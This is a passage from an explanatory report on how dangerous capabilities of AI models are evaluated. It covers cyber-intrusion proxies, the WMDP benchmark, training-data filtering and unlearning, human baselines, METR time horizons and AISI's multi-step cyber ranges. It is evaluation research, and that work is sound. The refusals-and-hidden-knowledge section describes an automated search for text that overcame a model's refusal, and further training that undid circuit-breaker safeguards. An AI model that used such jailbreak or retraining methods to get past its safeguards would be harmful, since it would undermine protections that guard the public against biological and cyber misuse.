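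The attacker could also choose among targets. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that when a network turned out to be well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. A model attacking a test network can't do that. If an attacker is content to damage any of a thousand companies, the proxy has to be no harder than breaking into the weakest of them.

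Like the firewall campaign, most data breaches begin without the exploitation of a software flaw. Verizon (2026), a telecoms company that reviews breaches every year, found that 31 percent began that way, up from 20 percent a year earlier according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Instead of finding a flaw, an attacker can, for example, buy stolen login details. These figures cover all sorts of organisations, so they can't show how many routes a well-run power company leaves open. A developer making an inability claim about power companies would need evidence about those companies in particular.

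One remedy is to write a separate proxy for each route, and another is to look for a stage that every route shares. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses data on past incidents and interviews with experts to find "bottlenecks", the difficult stages of an attack. This can show where help from AI would matter most, but attackers can sometimes avoid a difficult stage. For example, finding a new flaw in a firewall is hard, but the FortiGate attacker did not need to do it.

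### Working through a network intrusion

Suppose the threat task is to disable an important server inside a company. An outsider would have to study the company, get into one of its computers, obtain attack tools, move from computer to computer until they reached the server, and disable it before anyone intervened.

A designer could turn this into a small test of lateral movement. The test network has two computers and no defenders. The model starts on one computer with an ordinary employee's account, a map of the network and a set of standard tools. It gets fifty attempts, and it passes if it runs one harmless command on the other computer.

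For each thing removed, the designer can ask whether some real attackers would be spared it and whether their task might be easier still:

| Removed from the attack | Could a real attacker be spared it? | Could the real task be easier still? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the company | Yes, if the attacker works there | Yes, if the attacker already knows the server's password |
| Getting into the first computer | Yes, if the attacker works there or buys a login | Yes, if the login belongs to an administrator |
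| Obtaining tools | Yes, because some are free | Yes, if a skilled accomplice operates them |
| Getting past defenders | Yes, at a badly protected company | No |
| Succeeding in only a few attempts | Yes, if any of many companies will do | Yes, if one company uses the same password on every computer |
| Disabling the server | No, if the aim is to disable it | No |

The designer had to remove any obstacle that some attackers might not face, because leaving it in would have made the test harder than the real attack for them. Removing the final step of disabling the server was optional, but it adds a margin of safety because a model that cannot reach the server cannot go on to disable it.

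The last column shows that the test may still be too hard. A model might fail to get from an ordinary account to the second computer but still be able to advise someone who has bought an administrator's login. The designer could give the model an administrator's account and use the same password on both computers, but then almost any model that can type a command would pass.

It may be better to narrow the claim to sites that comply with security standards. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing against the security products that meet the standards required of critical infrastructure in the decision-maker's country. If those standards also ruled out shared passwords, the designer could build the test network to the lowest level of security they permit. The model's failure would then be evidence about sites that comply, but the developer would need other evidence about sites that don't.

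The test still leaves out the human attacker, who might be a software developer who works at the company and can correct the model's mistakes. To cover that case, evaluators would have to let someone with similar skills work with the model.

### The cost of an easy test

Models soon pass an easy test, but a pass shows little about whether they could cope with everything the designer left out. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts who could use the internet, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

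Evaluators can restore some of the difficulty, but failures then become less convincing. AISI finds that without its token limit, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can complete reliably. The limit lets AISI keep comparing models, but an attacker with enough money can buy more tokens, so a failure under the limit is weak evidence that the model could not do the task.

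## What can harmless stand-in tasks tell us about hazardous ones?

Evaluators can build a proxy by replacing the threat task with a *benign analogue*, a harmless task that needs the same skills. In the laboratory trial behind Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, for example, novices tried to produce adeno-associated virus, which is harmless. Because an analogue is meant to remove the danger, it can be as hard as the threat task or even harder, unlike a proxy made by simplifying that task.

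Evaluators who draw conclusions from an analogue assume that ability transfers, meaning that models that do better on the analogue also do better on the hazardous task, and models that do worse on one do worse on the other. This assumption is weaker than the necessity premise, but it is the most that evaluators can plausibly claim for many analogues. For example, no attacker needs the answer to one particular exam question, but a model that gets most of a large set of questions wrong probably doesn't know the subject.

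### Knowledge close to the hazard

The WMDP questions are a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 4,157 four-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000.

The question writers started from threat models. In biology, they followed the making of a weapon from the first idea through design, construction and testing, and considered what an attacker would need to know at each stage. They couldn't publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. For instance, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to creating new viruses. Chemistry questions about obtaining or synthesising a substance range from harmless to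 very sensitive, and the writers chose some near the boundary. A cyberweapon has several components, such as the parts that spread and trigger it, and a question can cover just one of them.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues dropped these immediately. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers advised on US export controls. The screening removed 122 biology questions.

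Li and colleagues' questions cover the release of a biological agent mainly through the history of past attacks, and they deliberately added nothing further about releasing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A model might therefore know a great deal about releasing such a pathogen without its score reflecting that knowledge.

The computer security questions are uneven for a different reason. Li and colleagues concentrated on what they consider the hardest stage of many attacks, finding weaknesses and building the means to exploit them. They wrote 1,455 questions about that stage and only 21 about reconnaissance, which is gathering information about a target. A model could do badly overall and still be useful to somebody like the FortiGate attacker, who looked for exposed devices with weak passwords.

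Li and colleagues intend WMDP mainly as a rule-out test. They say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. The first claim is plausible when the user relies on the model's memory, but less convincing when the user can give the model the relevant papers to read.

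### Routine laboratory work

Other analogues test skills that scientists use every day. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may not capture the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short.

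Somebody making a dangerous virus would face the same kind of ambiguity, for example when deciding whether cells died of infection or contamination. But an AI agent that interprets data well has only shown that it can help after the person has run the experiment and recorded it properly.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, examines how agents decide what to do after the interpretation. It uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues then mark its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria tied to what the laboratory decided. The two best of the five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8 and 40.5 percent of the criteria.

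These agents interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they knew enough biology to do better. A human partner could give such a hint, although a complete novice might not know which one was needed. The marking may also penalise an agent that proposes a sensible experiment other than the one the laboratory chose. Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that a solver passed trivially, so a poor score is weaker evidence of inability.

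A good result may also fail to carry over. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a way to test what models can contribute in the laboratory, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). GPT-5 suggested changes to a molecular cloning procedure, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and get cells to copy them. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports a 79-fold improvement in efficiency.

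Cloning is also useful for building viruses, so the result is somewhat relevant to the threat. But more efficient cloning helps an attacker only if cloning is what limits them. Someone who already gets enough DNA from the ordinary procedure would gain little, and might still be unable to grow the virus.

### Simulated targets

In computer security, a stand-in task can be almost identical to the hazardous one. Evaluators can install the same software, with the same flaw, on a computer they own. The commands that break into that computer should also break into any other computer set up the same way. The exercise is harmless because the evaluators own the machine, so it is safer to assume that results transfer here than between two different viruses.

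Inferring from a model's failure that it lacks a dangerous capability becomes less safe when evaluators simulate a whole organisation. Leaving out the defenders makes the simulation easier than a real attack, but the simulation may also lack things that make a real company easier to attack. Employees leave passwords in old emails and forget to switch off test servers, and someone designing a tidy simulated network may not think to include either. A model that is good at searching through clutter could then fail in the simulation but succeed against a real company.

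### Does performance transfer?

There are two main reasons to expect a model's results on harmless tasks to help predict its results on hazardous ones. First, the two kinds of work often share techniques. For example, a cell culture needs much the same care whatever virus it will hold. Second, models differ in general ability, and a model that reads instructions carefully and notices its own mistakes has an advantage on both kinds of task.

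Even a strong correlation allows exceptions, though. Suppose the correlation across many models is 0.8 and both scores follow a bell curve. A model one standard deviation below average on the analogue would have about a 9 percent chance of being above average on the hazardous task. Much of the correlation could also come from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. The correlation might be lower among the leading models, which developers most need to judge.

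Li and colleagues could test the assumption directly because they had kept the 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. They gave the public and private questions to two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They then applied a method of *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, and tested both models again.

Unlearning reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, and Yi's from 76.3 to 30.9 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Each model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because Li and colleagues changed the models' knowledge and found that the public and private scores fell together.

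The test is still narrow. Li and colleagues used the same writing process and multiple-choice format for the private and public questions. The unlearning also drew on papers that the question writers had used for the biology questions, so it may have removed knowledge common to both sets. The result supports using the public questions in place of the private ones, but it doesn't show that a score on either set predicts how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

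Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison because the hazardous questions are deliberately withheld. For laboratory work, a direct comparison would require someone to carry out the hazardous task. Researchers could get some evidence by comparing two harmless tasks, for instance by checking whether success in producing one harmless virus predicts success with another that is harder to grow. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for a dangerous virus.

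### Filtering the training data

A developer can deliberately break the link between general and hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

The strong filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. These made up about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a second program to check the flagged documents and keep the ones that seemed harmless.

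O'Brien and colleagues also found that some WMDP questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gave an accuracy of 46 percent. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answer choices, without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated out the 405 biology questions that all three had guessed correctly. The filtered and unfiltered models had the following accuracy:

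| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the questions that were harder to guess, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. General knowledge hardly changed, with the unfiltered model scoring 45.7 percent on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, and the model with the weak filter scoring 44.7 percent. An evaluator relying on those scores would have expected the two models to know a similar amount about biological threats.

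MMLU mostly covers subjects far from biology, so it is a very distant analogue. In the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, Zephyr largely kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. A general biology test, though a closer analogue than MMLU, could therefore have missed a loss that a virology test would have detected. The closest analogues are the most informative, but they are also the most likely to contain something that nobody should publish.

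A test of general biology would tend to overstate the danger of a filtered model, which is the safer mistake for a developer claiming that the model lacks a dangerous capability. But the test could understate the danger of a model trained on a specialist archive, because that model might do poorly on general laboratory questions and still know the few facts an attacker needed.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filtered model did badly only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. They trained it and the unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, which they had also filtered. Both models gained about two percentage points on the harder-to-guess questions, so the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model knew less.

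A model that knows less about a hazardous subject may still be able to help a user who supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model and tested their models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, so a user who can find the right paper may be able to get around the filter. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, such a user could also read the paper without the model, so the model might add little. But their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it.

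O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's list of terms from documents associated with WMDP, then used WMDP to measure the result. If a dangerous topic is missing from WMDP, the filter may have left it in the training data, and the test would not reveal it. Larger models might also infer some of the filtered-out facts from the science left in their training data, and experiments on small models can't rule this out.

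### Refusals and hidden knowledge

A model that refuses to answer a question can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Models are more likely to refuse when a question sounds dangerous, so refusals can make a model look worse at the hazardous version of a task than at the harmless one. A developer could then conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer when a safeguard is stopping it from answering.

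Li and colleagues avoid ordinary refusals in WMDP by taking the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write a response. This requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't help if training has taught the model to favour a wrong letter while the model still contains the right answer.

They looked for such hidden knowledge after unlearning by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity. Trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the probe did only slightly better than chance. They also took one biology and one computer security question, reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and ran an automated search for text that would overcome the refusal. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer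 than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are very few, but the contrast is what one would expect if the original model had the answer but refused to give it, and the unlearned model no longer had it in usable form.

Further training is a harder test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop people from teaching the knowledge back to a model whose parameters they can download. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Its effect on the biology scores quickly wore off when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text with no special connection to biological threats. Before that training, the model would have scored poorly on WMDP, but concluding from that score that it lacked the knowledge would have been wrong for anyone able to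 retrain it.

The filtered models were much more resistant. Wikipedia text did not restore their knowledge, and they still resisted substantially through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. But none of the models, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who combined that training with a passage containing the answer.

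## How do human baselines show how hard a proxy is?

OpenAI's model o3 scored 78 percent on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct protocols, and 44 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virus research. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), human experts averaged 79 percent on ProtocolQA and 22 percent on the VCT. So o3 was about level with the experts on ProtocolQA and scored twice as high as they did on the VCT, even though its own score was much lower on the VCT.

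A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the test given to the model. Evaluators usually need baselines for more than one group. If experts average 79 percent and novices average 75 percent rather than 30, the test hardly measures expertise. Baselines also show how often capable people fail the proxy, which is a rough guide to how often capable models would.

### Turning a baseline into a threshold

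Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers in their template for cyber attacks. The lowest tier is a novice with no technical skills, followed by the technical non-expert, the apprentice, and the practitioner, who has three to ten years of professional experience. The highest is a well-resourced state that may spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation.

The threshold is the score apprentices get on the hacking challenges using only internet search, but evaluators also need to know how non-experts score under the same conditions. Suppose non-experts solve 10 percent of the challenges and apprentices solve 35 percent. A non-expert who solves 20 percent with the model's help has improved a lot but is still below the threshold. If apprentices had solved only 12 percent, the challenges would barely distinguish them from non-experts, and a score below the threshold would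 be very weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

The threshold is also only as precise as the baseline. If the developer tested ten apprentices and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 24 to 46 percent. A developer claiming that a model lacks the capability should set the threshold at the lower end, because a non-expert who solves 24 percent of the challenges may already be as capable as an average apprentice. Even that may be too high, since some apprentices score well below average and can presumably still carry out attacks.

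A baseline can make a threshold impossible to reach. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4. In a trial on planning to acquire a bioweapon, people using only the internet scored 25 percent, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for serious concern was five times that baseline, or 125 percent. The threshold makes sense if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic's published description didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether any model could cross it.

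### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the VCT. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a conference. All had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

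Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts and threw out any that they could answer by searching the web. The remaining 322 questions cover virology methods that could be misused and closely related methods, but exclude general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

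To get a baseline, SecureBio asked virologists for their areas of expertise and gave each a set of questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, the virologists had not written or reviewed any of the questions they answered. Even with internet access, they averaged only 22.1 percent.

The virologists answered different sets of questions, and some sets may have been harder than others, so SecureBio compared each virologist's score with the model's on the same set. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6 percent on the whole test, was in the 81st percentile, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6 percent, was in the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the comparison was published.

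The scoring partly explains why the experts did so badly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a version of the test from July 2026, in which each question has four to ten statements. To get any credit, the person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone with an independent 77 percent chance of judging each of six statements correctly would get the whole question right only 21 percent of the time. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 questions in this version that don't need an image, so they may know a good deal more than their score suggests. The best of the 13 open models in the comparison scored 56.4 percent.

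SecureBio further explains that the answer to each question is the solution a few virologists agreed on, which individual experts often miss. In a real laboratory, they would ask colleagues who had used the technique for years. Models may do better because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. Models also consistently disagreed with the official answer on a few questions. If some of those official answers are wrong, the test slightly understates what the models know.

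### Grading cyber tasks by skill

AISI grades its hacking tasks at four levels, from novice to expert, by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates the apprentice level with less than a year of experience and the expert level with more than ten. Models completed 9 percent of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50 percent two years later. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task.

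Results at the lowest skill levels are the most useful for supporting a claim of inability. A model that fails most novice-level tasks probably can't do much hacking by itself, but one that fails only the expert-level tasks could still be as good as many competent attackers.

However, a level doesn't show how often people with that much experience succeed. A model that completes half of the apprentice-level tasks is about as good as real apprentices if they also complete half, but much worse if they complete 90 percent. Evaluators would have to give the tasks to a group of apprentices to find out.

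The names of the levels can also be misleading. An apprentice in the template by Goemans and colleagues has one to three years of experience, so a model could reach AISI's apprentice level and still be below the template's apprentice threshold. The two definitions differ even though four of the seven people who wrote the template worked at AISI.

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with human experts on more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject. The experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. The best models have exceeded the biology baseline by 60 percent, which gives them about 61 percent of the available marks, still short of mastery.

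### Rating tasks by time

Another way to rate a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, developed this method because models soon reach the maximum score on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare an early model with a recent one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes to express a model's ability as its *time horizon*, the length of task that it can complete with a given probability. The tasks come from software engineering and research. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

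1. Skilled people attempt a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or estimates how long the task would take if it has no measured time.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

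Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* identifies the curve as a logistic one, which we can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. The model would then complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

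A model with a four-hour horizon may therefore still be able to complete longer tasks. If its attempts at a sixteen-hour task were independent, an attacker who let it try ten times would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. An 80 percent horizon, which AISI uses for its hacking tasks, better indicates what a model can do reliably but is even less useful for ruling out what it can do occasionally. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, but it would have had some chance of completing much longer tasks.

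Few of the longest tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The previous version had 14 such tasks, 6 of them with measured times.

One reason is probably that METR gave people limited time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, participants in the original study ran out of time after eight hours. Long tasks are also expensive to measure. Timing three people on a forty-hour task would take three working weeks of skilled labour, and if all three failed, there would be no completion time to use. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* acknowledges that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needs much longer ones as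 models improve.

The time limit can also distort the measured times because METR counts only the people who succeed. Suppose five people attempt a task. Two finish, in five and seven hours, and the other three have to stop after eight hours but would have needed 12, 15 and 20. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 5.9 hours, whereas the geometric mean for all five would have been about 10.5. A model that can do this task gets credit for a six-hour task when the typical person would need ten, so it looks less capable than it is. That is the more dangerous mistake when a developer wants to show that the model lacks a capability.

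Estimated times may be too high or too low. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. METR gets these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts at them. If the people estimating human times tended to underestimate long tasks, every sample would contain the same error and the interval wouldn't account for it.

Changing the tasks can also change the results substantially. When METR released the new version in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the human time for 26 others. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation.

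A more basic problem is that models have uneven abilities, so a task that takes people a long time may be easy for a model, as AISI acknowledges. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes people. It describes the effect as unclear, but relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside their existing confidence intervals.

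### Problems with human baselines

A baseline depends on whom the evaluators recruit. AISI's biology and chemistry experts had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. People who work in policy may know a lot about biological weapons but very little about why a cell culture has died. If many of them took part, the average score would understate what laboratory biologists know.

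Even laboratory biologists may do badly outside their own speciality. SecureBio tried to avoid this in the VCT by matching questions to each person's expertise. That is harder with a test such as World-Class Biology, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses, because some questions require combining findings from several fields. PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14 percent on that test. A team with one specialist from each field might do far better, and some of the attackers that developers worry about would be teams.

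People also need a reason to try hard. METR paid participants extra for speed or success. This helps, but a bonus for speed could encourage someone to abandon a task they would have solved slowly. Even with a bonus, participants may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data on human performance makes an inability case less credible.

In cyber security, there may be no people to test. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It has very few measured times for the six longest tasks, and acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower.

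These problems can bias an inability claim in either direction. Suppose bored volunteers score 20 percent on a test where they could have scored 40. If a developer uses 20 percent as its threshold, models will cross it sooner, which errs on the side of caution. The low baseline also makes the test look harder than it is, so a model's failure may be better evidence of inability than it seems. But if the developer recruits only outstanding experts, the threshold will be too high, and a model as good as an ordinary expert may stay below it.

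Readers can only judge how hard a proxy is from a human baseline if the developer describes the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also give the statistics and explain how the test conditions differed for people and models, including the resources people could use. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

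Differences in test conditions can matter a great deal. On the VCT, the experts could search the internet, whereas the models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* had no tools. The models still did better, which makes their advantage more impressive. If they had done worse, the missing tools might have been the reason.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares spring 2025 reports by three AI developers with the STREAM standard. All three developers gave some of the details STREAM recommends, but they reported many of them inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

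### What "below expert" means

On BioLP-bench, another test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34 percent and experts averaged 38 percent. The experts also failed most of the questions, and many of them probably scored lower than the model. A developer could still truthfully report that the model was below expert level.

If a developer sets the pass mark at the median expert score, half of the experts fail by definition. If capable models failed equally often, the test would resemble the hard proxy in the earlier invented example, where a failure lowered the probability that the model was capable only from 20 to 12 percent. The VCT has the same problem. Its experts got about 78 percent of the questions wrong, yet many of them presumably work with viruses successfully, so a person can evidently do virology without passing this test.

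AI Frontiers warns that companies have begun to set thresholds so high that a real virologist skilled enough to cause serious harm might count as "not concerning enough". A developer could lower the pass mark to a score that 95 percent of experts exceed. But on a test as hard as the VCT, the weakest experts may score so low that this pass mark would be close to the score from guessing. A better rule-out test would use easier questions that nearly every virologist answers correctly.

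Experts are an imperfect substitute for models that have the dangerous capability. Not every virologist could make a dangerous virus, and those who could may also score highest on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). If so, a model's low score is better evidence of inability than it appears from the experts' average score. Researchers can't check this safely, because they would have to ask virologists to make a dangerous virus.

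A low score also doesn't show that a model would be useless to a novice. SecureBio removed questions from the VCT that non-experts could answer with a web search, so a model that scored 15 percent, well below the expert average, would still be solving some problems that a novice probably couldn't solve that way. Only studies of novices working with models can show whether the novice could recognise the right answers and use them in a laboratory.

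## What does a score of zero leave unmeasured?

A human baseline gives evaluators something to compare a model's score with, but the comparison is of little use if every model they test scores zero. One of those models might be hopeless at the task and another close to succeeding. A test has a *floor effect* if models that differ in ability like this all score at or near zero on it. A developer that bases an inability claim on such a test doesn't know how much the model, or the way people use it, would have to change before the claim became false.

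### The arithmetic of long tasks

Floor effects are common in long tasks because a single mistake can fail the whole task. Suppose an attack requires 32 steps in a row, one failure ends the attempt, and the model completes each step independently with probability p. The probability of completing the whole attack is then p^32.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed | Chance that ten runs all fail |
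|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 0.1% |

A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would probably both score zero in ten runs, even though the second is about 43 times as likely to complete a given run. Improving from 90 to 98 percent on each step takes the model from rarely completing the attack to completing it about half the time. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slightly lower error rate can therefore look like a new capability that appeared suddenly.

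Real tasks usually leave more room for failure, because an attacker who fails at a step can often try it again. If the model could attempt each step twice, its chance per step would rise from 90 to 99 percent and its chance of completing the attack from 3 to 72 percent. But this assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, and a model that doesn't know the necessary technique will probably fail both times. The table illustrates how quickly the chance of success can change, but it isn't suitable for predicting how a particular model will do.

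### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Results on AISI's cyber ranges show a floor effect. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical equipment.

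AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) reports tests of seven models on the ranges, from OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On The Last Ones, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8.

Larger budgets also helped. The models' progress was roughly log-linear, which we can write as

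steps = a + b × log10(tokens),

where a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the model needs no particular skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens.

Even so, no model finished. The best run on The Last Ones reached 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never got past 3.

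In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The following results show how much a pass-or-fail score would have missed:

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps completed | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0% |
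| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 30% |

The step counts show that models were getting further into the network between August 2024 and February 2026. The last column alone shows no progress over that period, and then a model that succeeded almost a third of the time.

In May, AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 AISI first announced, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

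Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. The newer checkpoint may therefore have improved less on The Last Ones than the figures suggest. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of a change, because the earlier checkpoint could not complete it.

These networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

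A zero can also mislead readers about which skill the model lacks. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April, AISI warned that this did not necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. The test therefore gave little evidence about what the model could do if someone got it past that network.

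### Testing each milestone separately

A *milestone* is an intermediate step that evaluators score separately. AISI counted how many steps each model completed in a continuous run. Evaluators can also start the model at each milestone, as though it had already completed the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 for tasks that models almost never complete, and Højmark and colleagues tested how well it works.

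The method multiplies the success rates at the separate milestones:

P(whole task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the second) × …

Suppose a task has five milestones and the model passes each one 20 percent of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 3,125 runs, so an evaluator who ran the whole task a hundred times would almost certainly record a zero. If the evaluator instead tested each milestone separately a hundred times, they would see about 20 successes at each and could estimate the overall rate fairly well.

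Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants, and involved running programs and solving logic and mathematics problems. They ran the models, mainly GPT-4o, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times at each milestone.

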